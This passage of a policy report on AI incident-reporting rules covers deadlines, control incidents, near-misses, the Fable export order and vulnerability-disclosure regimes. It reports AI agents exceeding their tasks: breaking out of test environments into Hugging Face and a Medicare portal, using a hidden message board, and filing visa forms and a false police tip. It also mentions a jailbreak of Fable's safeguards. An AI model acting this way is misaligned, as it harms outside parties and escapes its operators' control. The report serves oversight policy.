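| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same incidents | 72 hours from determining that one occurred | State oversight office in the Department of Financial Services |
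| EU code of practice | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days from learning of the model's involvement | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| White House statement, 9 October 2026 | Incidents involving a company's models | Immediately | Affected parties and government |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices, October 2026 | Control incidents and near-misses, voluntarily | No fixed period | CAISI and the NSA, after any report the law requires |
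| AI Kill Switch Act, a bill | Covered incidents outside structured testing | 15 days | Department of Homeland Security |

### The White House statement of 9 October

The White House statement and the NIST, NSA and CISA practices followed Anthropic's October disclosures. Trump had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October ("super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI). The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads the force with three other officials. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the force's main product as a report on AI's risks and opportunities, due within 120 days.

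On 9 October, the day Anthropic published its findings, the force told AI companies that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, cooperate with the authorities, repair the harm and prevent it from happening again. "This notification and remediation process is not optional", the force said in a statement quoted in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026). The force also called the process a critical national security duty and warned that the government would not tolerate late notices, according to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*.

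Reporters described this as a mandate, but the statement included no penalty or means of enforcement. On 17 October, Clayton cited the visa applications to explain why the task force was still considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The day before, he had told CNBC that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Both can act only under existing laws, none of which clearly requires a developer to report that its agent filled in the wrong form.

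A company would still be unwise to ignore the statement, because the administration has other ways to pressure developers, including the export controls it imposed on Anthropic's Fable. But the statement doesn't help a compliance officer decide what counts as an incident or how many hours "immediately" allows.

### Control incidents in the October practices

A week later, on 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. The agencies define a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's explicit or implicit limits. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they contrast this kind of incident, in which the AI system is the source, with an ordinary cyber incident, in which a computer system or its information is the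 target. One event can be both, as happened at Hugging Face.

The agencies' examples of control incidents include moving machinery without authorisation, contacting outsiders and making unauthorised payments, so an incident doesn't have to involve hacking. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. This makes the definition far broader than California's, which mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe.

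To count as a control incident, an action must also be "uninstructed". If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them, the agencies treat the action as instructed, because the attacker directed it. The same applies to a model that someone has deliberately built with a back door. Claude's work for GTG-1002 wouldn't be a control incident, because Claude did what its users told it to do.

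The TechRadar article criticises this exclusion and objects that the practices address developers rather than victims. The exclusion is defensible, because a hijacked agent and an agent that exceeds its task need different fixes. But it leaves a gap in reporting, because both can do the same damage to a hospital. The second objection is only partly right. The practices don't advise potential victims on defending themselves, but they do tell developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties whose systems were used only to reach the final target.

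A developer that follows the practices first files any reports required by law, such as a cyber incident report to CISA, then voluntarily tells the NSA and CAISI (which the administration has renamed CAISSI). The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says developers should also share details with the public as early as feasible, where appropriate.

The voluntary report should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which system it got into. To support this, the developer keeps tamper-resistant logs, the agent's written reasoning, and the model weights from the time of the incident. It also has the key facts checked by people and by models from a different family than the one under investigation. Without this evidence, officials would learn, for example, that an agent had submitted a visa form but not whether it knew the form was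 real.

### What became of the federal reporting process

At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology, in charge of a committee on reporting and response. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* quotes the White House's description of the committee's task, which is to develop ways for companies to give the government "early warnings and systemized notifications" of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". A jailbreak is a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards. Unlike the October practices, Michael's process could therefore cover both people who misuse a model and models that misbehave by themselves.

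On 12 November, Michael told the force about progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents. In early December, officials met the AI companies again. The companies promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), and board committees are to meet by 31 January 2027. The White House does not appear to have published a reporting process, even in draft.

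The force's 120 days end on 1 February 2027 if they started with Trump's announcement, or on 12 February if they started with the first meeting. A process could be in place by then, but it would probably be voluntary, because the White House account of the first meeting mentioned no new laws or rules and Trump has rejected calls for more regulation. NIST is also revising its general guide to incident response and may add a second part on misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Until the process or the revised guide is ready, a developer with something to report has to choose among several federal offices, much as it would with a new capability.

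### When the deadlines would have expired

The Australian government received notice of the Medicare access on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. None of the American rules in the table would have applied to that notice, but it is a good test of their deadlines. The comparison below adds the Hugging Face intrusion and the Philadelphia tip, using the dates that PJ Media took from the police.

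| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 11 July (first day) | 18 June | 18 July |
| Developer found out | 20 July | August | 28 September |
| First known notice | 21 July, to the public | 10 September, to the government | 7 October, to the police |
| 72 hours from event | 14 July | 21 June | 21 July |
| 15 days from event | 26 July | 3 July | 2 August |
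| 72 hours from discovery | 23 July | 4 August to 3 September | 1 October |
| 15 days from discovery | 4 August | 16 August to 15 September | 13 October |

Even if OpenAI found out on the last day of August, its notice to Australia would have missed a 72-hour deadline. It would have met a 15-day deadline if OpenAI found out on 26 August or later, even though the government heard nothing for 84 days. Anthropic notified Philadelphia nine days after discovery, which would also have met the 15-day deadline, but the police still called the delay unacceptable.

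They were mostly complaining about slow detection. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip and nine more to report it, so complying with a 72-hour reporting rule would have shortened the wait only from 81 days to 75. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to find the access and then between 10 and 40 to report it, depending on which day in August it found the access. Detection took longer than reporting on any of those dates.

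Running the deadline from the event wouldn't solve this problem in practice, because a developer can't report something it doesn't know about. OpenAI would have been in breach on 21 June even though no one there had done anything since the access. The deadline has to run from discovery, and the rule needs a separate duty to look for incidents. For example, developers could be required to screen the logs of any run with possible internet access within seven days. With a 72-hour reporting deadline after that, Philadelphia would have heard by 28 July.

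Screening on that scale is feasible. Anthropic published the results of its review of more than 141,000 runs nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. But no review catches everything. Anthropic's first search concentrated on cybersecurity tests, and the false tip came from another kind of test. So the developer should also have to explain any gap of more than, say, 30 days between an event and its discovery.

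The rule must also define when an incident counts as discovered. If the reporting period starts only when a lawyer confirms that the incident meets the legal definition, a company can delay it by putting off the legal review. It would be better to start the period when an employee's observations or an automated monitor's output first give good reason to think that an agent reached an outside system. The EU's approach helps in cases like the Hugging Face intrusion because the period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI learned this on 20 July, four days after news of the intrusion came out.

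A deadline of 72 hours seems right for a first notice of an intrusion. A 15-day deadline would leave enough time for someone to use a stolen password many times, and the first notice needs only a few facts: which system the agent reached, when, whether it still has access, and whom to call. The victim should get this notice no later than the government does, because only the victim can lock the intruder out.

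### Testing the definitions

A short reporting deadline only helps if the rule covers the event, and the bill that responded most directly to the Hugging Face intrusion might not have covered it. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The department could then order a slowdown or a shutdown, and defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

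But a covered incident has to occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI has said the Hugging Face intrusion happened during an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced exploitation. The bill also applies only to systems that a company offers to others, and OpenAI had not released one of the models involved. OpenAI could therefore argue on two grounds that it had nothing to report.

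The bill's financial tests create another gap. A covered system must have cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and an operator that offers it to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Read literally, the revenue test would leave out a new model for its first year on sale, when its developer knows least about how it behaves.

Testing is excluded for a sensible reason. Developers have to let models attack systems to measure what the models can do, and a duty to report every successful attack on a practice network would overwhelm officials with reports and might discourage testing. But the exclusion should depend on where an attack ends up rather than where it starts, so a better clause would exclude an action only while it stays within systems whose owners have agreed to the test. The Hugging Face intrusion would then lose its exemption as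 soon as the agents reached someone else's computer.

The next table applies each rule to three cases, assuming the rule was in force and covered the developer. The entries are judgements, and a court could disagree with several of them.

| Rule | GTG-1002 | Hugging Face | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No, too little harm | Doubtful, and only if the agents deceived OpenAI | No |
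| EU code of practice | Probably, as a serious breach | Disputed, because it began in pre-release testing | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Unclear | Probably not | Probably not |
| White House statement | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| October practices | No, people directed it | Yes | Yes, if "significant" |

California's law is poorly suited to getting these incidents reported. Harm counts as the result of a catastrophic risk only if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. None of the incidents in this section came close to either threshold. The category for deceptive models might cover the Hugging Face incident, since the agents used an unauthorised message board, but using a hidden channel is not the same as deceiving the developer. A state that wants to learn about intrusions before they cause deaths would need a lower threshold.

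The EU entry depends instead on whether the test took place in real-world conditions. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but it doesn't exclude testing in those conditions. OpenAI could argue that it designed the test to run in isolation, and a regulator could reply that the conditions became real once the agents broke into a real company's systems.

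The October practices fit the intrusions best, but they are voluntary, and companies can dispute what counts as "significant". Anthropic could reasonably have considered one invented tip in a spam folder insignificant. Twenty visa applications are harder to dismiss, if only because the model looked for the real form after the practice version failed. A binding rule could avoid this dispute by covering any uninstructed action that enters an outside system, changes it or submits something to it without its owner's consent. Companies could report trivial cases in a monthly list and keep the 72-hour notice for intrusions, stolen data and false reports to emergency services or the police.

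### Near-misses

Under the October practices, developers should also report control near-misses, which are events that didn't become incidents but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Suppose an agent finds a hole in its test environment and tries to connect to a third party's server, but a network filter blocks it. Nobody outside the company is harmed, but the attempt shows that one layer of protection failed and that the agent will use the gap.

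The Philadelphia tip shows why people may disagree about what counts as a near-miss. It was close to one for the police, because the spam filter stopped the message before it could waste a detective's time. But the model had already sent the message to an outside organisation, and only that organisation's filter limited the effect, so for Anthropic it was a completed failure. A rule should judge the event from the developer's side, so that companies don't get credit for their victims' defences.

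GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, recommends extending incident reporting to near-misses and finding ways to encourage early, candid reports, according to Hoefer. The argument is that accidents are too rare to learn from quickly, while a collection of near-misses can reveal failures that keep almost happening. Hoefer adds that such a collection would show which safeguards catch the problem and which alarming behaviours rarely lead to harm. Aviation has collected near-miss reports for decades through a confidential system that NASA runs for pilots, controllers and mechanics.

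The argument for reporting failed attempts seems strong for AI agents, because developers use similar methods and probably make similar mistakes. Anthropic found its three intrusions only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. If OpenAI had earlier reported agents that tried and failed to get out of their test environment, Anthropic might have checked its own machines before any of them reached the internet.

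Reporting near-misses also has drawbacks, the most obvious of which is the volume of reports. Nobody knows how many near-misses occur for each intrusion. If there were 100, an invented figure, Anthropic's review would have produced 300 reports, and five companies with similar results would have sent 1,500. Kraprayoon and colleagues expected their 15-person office to handle at most 1,000 reports a year, and these would be in addition to the capability reports they designed it for.

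A simple count of near-misses would also make careful developers look dangerous, because a developer with good monitoring will find more near-misses than one that rarely reads its logs. Officials should therefore not publish these counts by company or use them to decide which companies to inspect more strictly. A candid report could help someone sue the developer, which gives its lawyers a reason to define "foreseeable risk" as narrowly as they can.

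Near-miss reports also take work. The October practices call for preserving evidence, searching for the root cause and writing an after-action report. Doing all this for each blocked connection would use up the time of the engineers who fix the problems. Most near-misses could go into a quarterly summary that groups them by the safeguard that failed and the one that worked.

A few shouldn't wait that long. A 72-hour notice makes sense if only one safeguard stopped an agent from reaching an outside system, or if the weakness is in software that other developers use. Suppose an agent gets through a flaw in a popular program for isolating test machines, and the last filter on the network stops it. The developer can repair its own machines the same day, but its competitors may be running tests with the same flawed program that night, and CAISI could warn them.

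## What governments do with the information

A government can easily pass on a warning about a flawed test program. With most reports, officials face harder choices, because they can help defenders prepare, restrict the model, or use it themselves for espionage and war. The Trump administration took a big step in each direction between 2 and 12 June 2026, and the steps soon interfered with each other.

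### Early access for defenders

Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026, is the best evidence so far of what defenders can achieve with a head start. Anthropic reported that by 22 May, it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. While testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier.

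Repairs lagged far behind. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. The table shows what happened to the serious flaws in those projects.

| Progress by 22 May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated them serious | 6,202 |
| Security firms or Anthropic had checked them | 1,752 |
| They proved to be real | 1,587 |
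| They proved to be real and serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had told the maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched them | 75 |

The 530 flaws include some that Anthropic sent to maintainers unchecked, at the maintainers' request. Timing also explains part of the gap, since finders usually give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw. But serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

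The backlog was still there in late summer. Writing for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, Garrity (2026) checked Anthropic's records in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. By then Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings of all severities and had told maintainers about roughly 2,500. Its public ledger listed 202 as fixed and its dashboard listed 421, so maintainers had fixed between about 8 and 17% of the flaws reported to them. At about 500 reports a month, Anthropic would need almost four years to report the rest.

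Many of those findings would turn out to be minor or false. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic had released too few details for anyone to judge its claims (Schneier, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*).

Even so, four years is far longer than the 4 to 7 months by which open-weight models trail the frontier, so attackers will probably be able to find many of the same flaws before anyone fixes them. Because fixing flaws now takes longer than finding them, a government that receives early notice can help most by paying people to check and repair software and by telling operators which few patches can't wait. It can also push measures that work without a patch, such as a second login step, safer default settings and good logs.

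### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

Executive Order 14409 required the Treasury to work with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. AI companies use their models to search software for flaws, the software's makers write patches, and operators of critical infrastructure install them, according to Mondaq's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative For Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*. A senior official said the aim was to avoid duplicate work on the same flaws and to have government and industry engineers check, rank and fix them (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*).

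Gold Eagle addresses the right part of the problem. But it can't order a company to fix anything, and at the launch the administration didn't say which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The administration also didn't say how long findings would stay inside the programme or whether a software maker could warn its own customers. A bank outside the programme might keep using software that dozens of insiders know is unsafe.

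The clearinghouse's funding and legal protections were also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for it in its 2027 budget. Companies that share information about threats rely on legal protections from 2015, which as of July were due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*. Experts interviewed by Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, thought the government had promised too much but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

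Capability reports would make that easier. If officials had the report on Heron, the invented model that broke into a popular mail server, they could ask Gold Eagle's members to search mail servers before Heron's first customers got access.

### The June 2026 export-control order

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted Glasswing partners. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had informed the government about the launch several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

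Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way round Fable's safeguards. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. Axios reports that Amazon shared its findings with officials that night and that at least five other companies also called officials.

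The next day, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. they gave the company 90 minutes, according to a source there. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable. The order covered every foreign national anywhere, including those on Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

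The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce often uses such letters to stop sales of chip technology to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Lutnick cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia (15 C.F.R. § 744.22) and a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology (50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)). He said such users might get hold of the models, according to the Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic objected that the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

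The legal basis for treating access to Fable as an export looks weak. Export rules cover sending technology abroad or releasing it to a foreigner inside the United States, but Fable's users see only its answers, not the model's weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and that it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can partly copy a model by training another one on its answers, but the rules on releases to foreigners already exempt the machine-readable version of ordinary software, which people can also reverse-engineer with enough effort.

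On 23 June, a company sued over the order. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already asked Lutnick, in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), whether Commerce had skipped legally required consultation and public notice. Commerce lifted the controls a week after the lawsuit began, so the court may never rule on whether they were lawful.

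### How serious the finding was

In Amazon's demonstration, Fable identified several software flaws and wrote code to exploit one of them. Anthropic later gave the same exploit task to at least eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all completed it, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions any defender would ask.

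Officials were angrier about the company's reaction. Trump's adviser David Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix or withdraw the model, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix or pause Fable. Both accounts could be true. The public evidence suggests that the finding gave attackers little or no extra help, but most of that evidence comes from Anthropic.

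Lutnick lifted the order in two stages. On 26 June, he let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July. The controls lasted 18 days, and the public was without Fable for about 19.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stops harmless coding requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, notice of significant jailbreaks and misuse, and computing power for official tests. It also agreed to join the clearinghouse.

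The order did some damage to the government's own defensive plans. People who protect important software lost access to Mythos 5, the version meant for them, for two weeks because of a problem with the safeguards on Fable.

### Lessons for a company deciding whether to report

The facts don't give developers much reason to tell the government as little as possible. Anthropic's own notices didn't cause the order, and a developer can't stop its investors, customers or rivals from calling the White House. Silence would also be risky for the most capable models, because an official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration.

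Telling the government early didn't protect Anthropic. US officials had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and the administration still shut the model down within a day of hearing from Amazon. If Anthropic had found and reported the jailbreak itself, the same officials would have had the same power over its product, with no published standard for using it. This gives developers a real reason to hesitate before reporting a borderline finding.

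A company can reduce the risk by sending a technical office such as CAISI a written report that includes a plan to fix the problem. It should also have an outside tester compare the finding with what weaker models can do. Anthropic made that comparison itself, in calls with officials who were already preparing an order. The officials had some reason to discount it, because the company was defending its own launch.

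A shared scale for rating jailbreaks would also help. Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft are drafting one that scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to discover. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would have scored close to zero on added capability.

The government has more to fix than companies do. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes that each review end in one of a few defined outcomes, with written reasons and a right of appeal. It would also let the developer release the model if the time for review runs out. Rules like these would let a company estimate how much a frank report might hurt it.

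### NSPM-11 and the NSA's two roles

On 5 June, a week before the export-control order, Trump signed a memorandum on the government's own use of AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". Agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to speed up their purchases from several suppliers and close the gap between what they can use and what the public can buy. They also had to start sharing models and data with each other.

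The memorandum doesn't require developers to report anything, but an agency ordered to get the best models quickly would want a report showing which model is best at breaking into networks.

The NSA spies on foreign communications, and its director also decides which models count as covered. NSPM-11 gave the director a role in writing standard tests for national security AI and directed the agency's AI Security Center to work with developers to protect their models from theft.

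The NSA's experience with real intrusions is a good reason to combine these jobs. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the agency's first chief responsible AI officer, adds in CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the agencies depend on models they did not design and cannot replicate, which is a reason to inspect them closely. But the NSA can gain from a flaw that stays unfixed. It also has a reason to classify a model as covered if that helps it get early access.

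NSPM-11 forbids unlawful surveillance and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for obeying the ban. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, dismisses such assurances as lip service.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic and the Pentagon argued for months over who decides how the armed forces may use a model. Anthropic wanted to rule out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger military systems, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

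The Pentagon held that Congress and elected leaders should set the limits on military force, and that a supplier shouldn't be able to veto an operation. Anthropic replied that the law did not yet account for what AI can do with people's data, and that current models weren't reliable enough to control weapons on their own. US forces were using Claude to plan strikes on Iran at about the same time, so the Pentagon evidently found it useful even while calling it a risk.

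NSPM-11 adopted the Pentagon's position. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that their people "depend on for their missions". They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) highlights this requirement for government suppliers. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for testing and for sharing information about threats, so an agency could keep receiving reports from a company whose products it no longer buys.

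The Pentagon was already a customer, so this dispute didn't start with a capability report. Still, a developer that reports a valuable military capability might expect the government to ask for it, perhaps for uses the developer forbids. Just Security noted speculation that the June export order was aimed at Anthropic because of the earlier dispute. Sacks denied any connection, and the public evidence doesn't settle the question.

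### Whether a report arms the government

All this supports the objection that reporting a dangerous capability to a government may help the government use it. The strength of this objection depends on what the developer hands over.

A written report like the one on Heron contains no exploits, so nobody can use it to break into a computer. An intelligence agency would learn mainly which model to ask for. But access to the model with its safeguards off gives officials a working tool for up to 30 days. If they test it on real software, they may find flaws, and an agency that attacks computers could keep those flaws secret and use them. The unpublished August framework may or may not forbid this.

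A list of unpatched flaws, which the clearinghouse collects, would help an attacker most directly. Governments have handled that kind of information for years, and the American and Chinese procedures are very different.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

When a US agency finds a software flaw that nobody else seems to know about, it can tell the software's maker or keep the flaw for spying. The government decides which through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, or VEP. Under the charter the White House published in 2017, the agency submits the flaw to a board drawn from the intelligence agencies, the Pentagon and civilian departments such as Commerce, the Treasury and Homeland Security. Members have five working days to say whether they have an interest in the flaw and about another week to agree on what to do. If they can't agree, they vote.

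The board considers how widely people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, and what intelligence the flaw could provide. Every year, it reconsiders any flaw it has decided to keep secret.

The charter favours disclosure, but little information about the process is public. In the 2023 fiscal year the government disclosed 39 flaws through it, ten of which were first reviewed in earlier years. It didn't reveal how many it kept secret. The NSA runs the board's secretariat, and flaws that involve agreements with partners or sensitive operations can be excluded from the normal vote.

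The number of flaws AI can find would also strain the VEP. Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 serious ones by late May, and a board that deals with flaws one at a time couldn't discuss even a tenth of them.

AI weakens the main argument for keeping a flaw secret, which is that nobody else will find it. Ablon and Bogart studied about 200 zero-day exploits for RAND in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) and estimated that outsiders rediscover about 5.7% of such flaws in a year. The rate is probably higher now that many organisations can search the same code with similar models. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. It would make sense for the government to disclose by default any flaw that a commercial model has found, because another customer can probably find it too.

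### China's 2021 rule

Since 1 September 2021, China has required companies that supply software or network equipment there to report security flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, with technical details, within two days of learning of them. The rule also restricts early publication and forbids people to give details of undisclosed flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

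Late in 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a critical flaw in Log4j, a free program, and told the American foundation that maintains the program. The flaw left hundreds of millions of devices open to attack. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not also promptly reported the flaw to the state.

*Sleight of Hand* (2023), a study by Cary and Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, provides the best public evidence on where these reports go. It found that the ministry shares them with China's national computer emergency team. That team's partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security, which conducts foreign espionage, and a security company that works with the Chinese military. People who attack foreign computers can therefore learn of a flaw before the product's maker has written a patch.

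It is harder to prove that China uses these reports in attacks. Microsoft's 2022 *Digital Defense Report* suggested that the rule was the reason Chinese state groups used more zero-days in its first year. But other attackers were also using many zero-days at the time, and neither Microsoft nor Cary and Del Rosso traced a particular flaw from a company's report to an attack.

| | US Vulnerabilities Equities Process | China's 2021 rule |
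|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Government agencies | Companies that supply the product |
| Deadline | As soon as practicable | Two days |
| Who receives the report | A board of security and civilian agencies | The industry ministry, which shares it with security bodies |
| Who decides whether spies can use the flaw | The board, by vote if necessary | No public procedure |
| Public record | A yearly count of disclosures | None on use by the state |

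A reporting duty on American developers would uncomfortably resemble China's rule, because private companies would have to give the state early notice of something useful to attackers. The resemblance would be much weaker if the reports left out individual flaws, went first to a civilian office and came with limits on how intelligence agencies could use them.

### Whether states would get the capability anyway

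The usual reply to the objection is that reporting hardly matters because powerful states will get the capability anyway. They can buy the model, build their own tools or wait a few months for an open-weight model. This is mostly right for a model that is about to go on sale, since a report gives an intelligence agency only a few weeks' advantage.

But the case for reporting depends on those six weeks being long enough to help defenders. If they are, they would also help attackers, who may make better use of them. A hacking team can use an exploit on the day it works, while defenders have to wait for a patch. The reply is even weaker for a model that a developer keeps for its own use, since without a report the government might not know that the model exists.

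How much harm this does depends partly on whom the agency attacks. Many Americans would be pleased if the NSA got better at spying on hostile states, but less so if it kept quiet about a flaw in software that their own hospitals use, and a German customer might object to both.

The objection is a better argument for limiting what the recipient can do than for keeping reports from the government. Withholding them wouldn't solve the problem, because intelligence agencies would still catch up and defenders would lose their warning.

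### Limits on the recipient

The first limit is to have CAISI receive the reports and the NSA agree in writing to use them only for defence until the model goes on sale. The same agreement could restrict officials' use of a test copy to testing. NSPM-11 shouldn't prevent this, since nobody's mission depends on a test copy. The developer should get the agreement signed before anyone at the agency starts to rely on the model, because after that NSPM-11 would make it hard to take the model back.

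Flaws found during government tests should go to the software's maker by default. An agency that wanted to keep a flaw secret would have to persuade a board like that of the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), preferably one chaired by a civilian. The PATCH Act, a 2017 bill that Congress didn't pass, would have written the VEP into law and put it under the Secretary of Homeland Security.

Someone must also check that the agencies keep to the agreement. The developer could log how officials use the model, but the NSA would object that the logs might reveal its targets. An inspector general with the right clearance could hold the logs instead. De Mooy wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. She would also require officials to notify an inspector general or Congress if they failed to report. The government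 already publishes yearly VEP figures, which suggests that it can release such counts without revealing secrets, though the VEP figures would be more useful if they included the flaws the government kept secret.

These limits depend on inspectors and legislators who can challenge an intelligence agency. They would be worth little in a country that has neither.

### Whether agencies have the staff

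Even a well-meaning government needs people who can understand the reports. The 15-person office that Kraprayoon and colleagues proposed would have roughly 3,450 working days a year, or about 35 per report if it received 100 reports and three and a half if it received 1,000. In three and a half days, an official can read a report, call the developer and forward the result. Checking the claim takes much longer when it needs new tests. AISI, for example, spent five months working on a single cyber range.

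The June order gives CISA much of the defensive work, including more help for states and infrastructure operators, but the agency lost about a third of its staff in 2025. CISA had no visible part in the Super Intelligence Force that Trump announced in October 2026, and the force faced doubts about its expertise, as Geller reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026). The White House hadn't shut CISA out completely, since the agency helped write the October practices on control incidents.

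CAISI has the most useful experience for receiving reports, but its position is uncertain. According to De Mooy, the administration reportedly told it days after the June order to stop publishing model assessments. CAISI still published its results on the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, so any such instruction had exceptions.

The administration plans to hire. The June order opens more routes into government for cybersecurity specialists, and NSPM-11 tells agencies to use special pay rates and build a reserve of outside AI experts. But the June order adds no money, and some of the best candidates for the reserve probably work for the companies whose models they would have to judge. Anthropic's offer of staff and computing power would also make officials depend on the company to help evaluate its own product.

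With so few people, an office should concentrate on the reports that could lead to an emergency patch or a restriction on a model. In June, officials took about a day to act on Amazon's jailbreak. A small team with access to several models could have used that day to test whether weaker models could do the same task.

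## Keeping the report from causing harm

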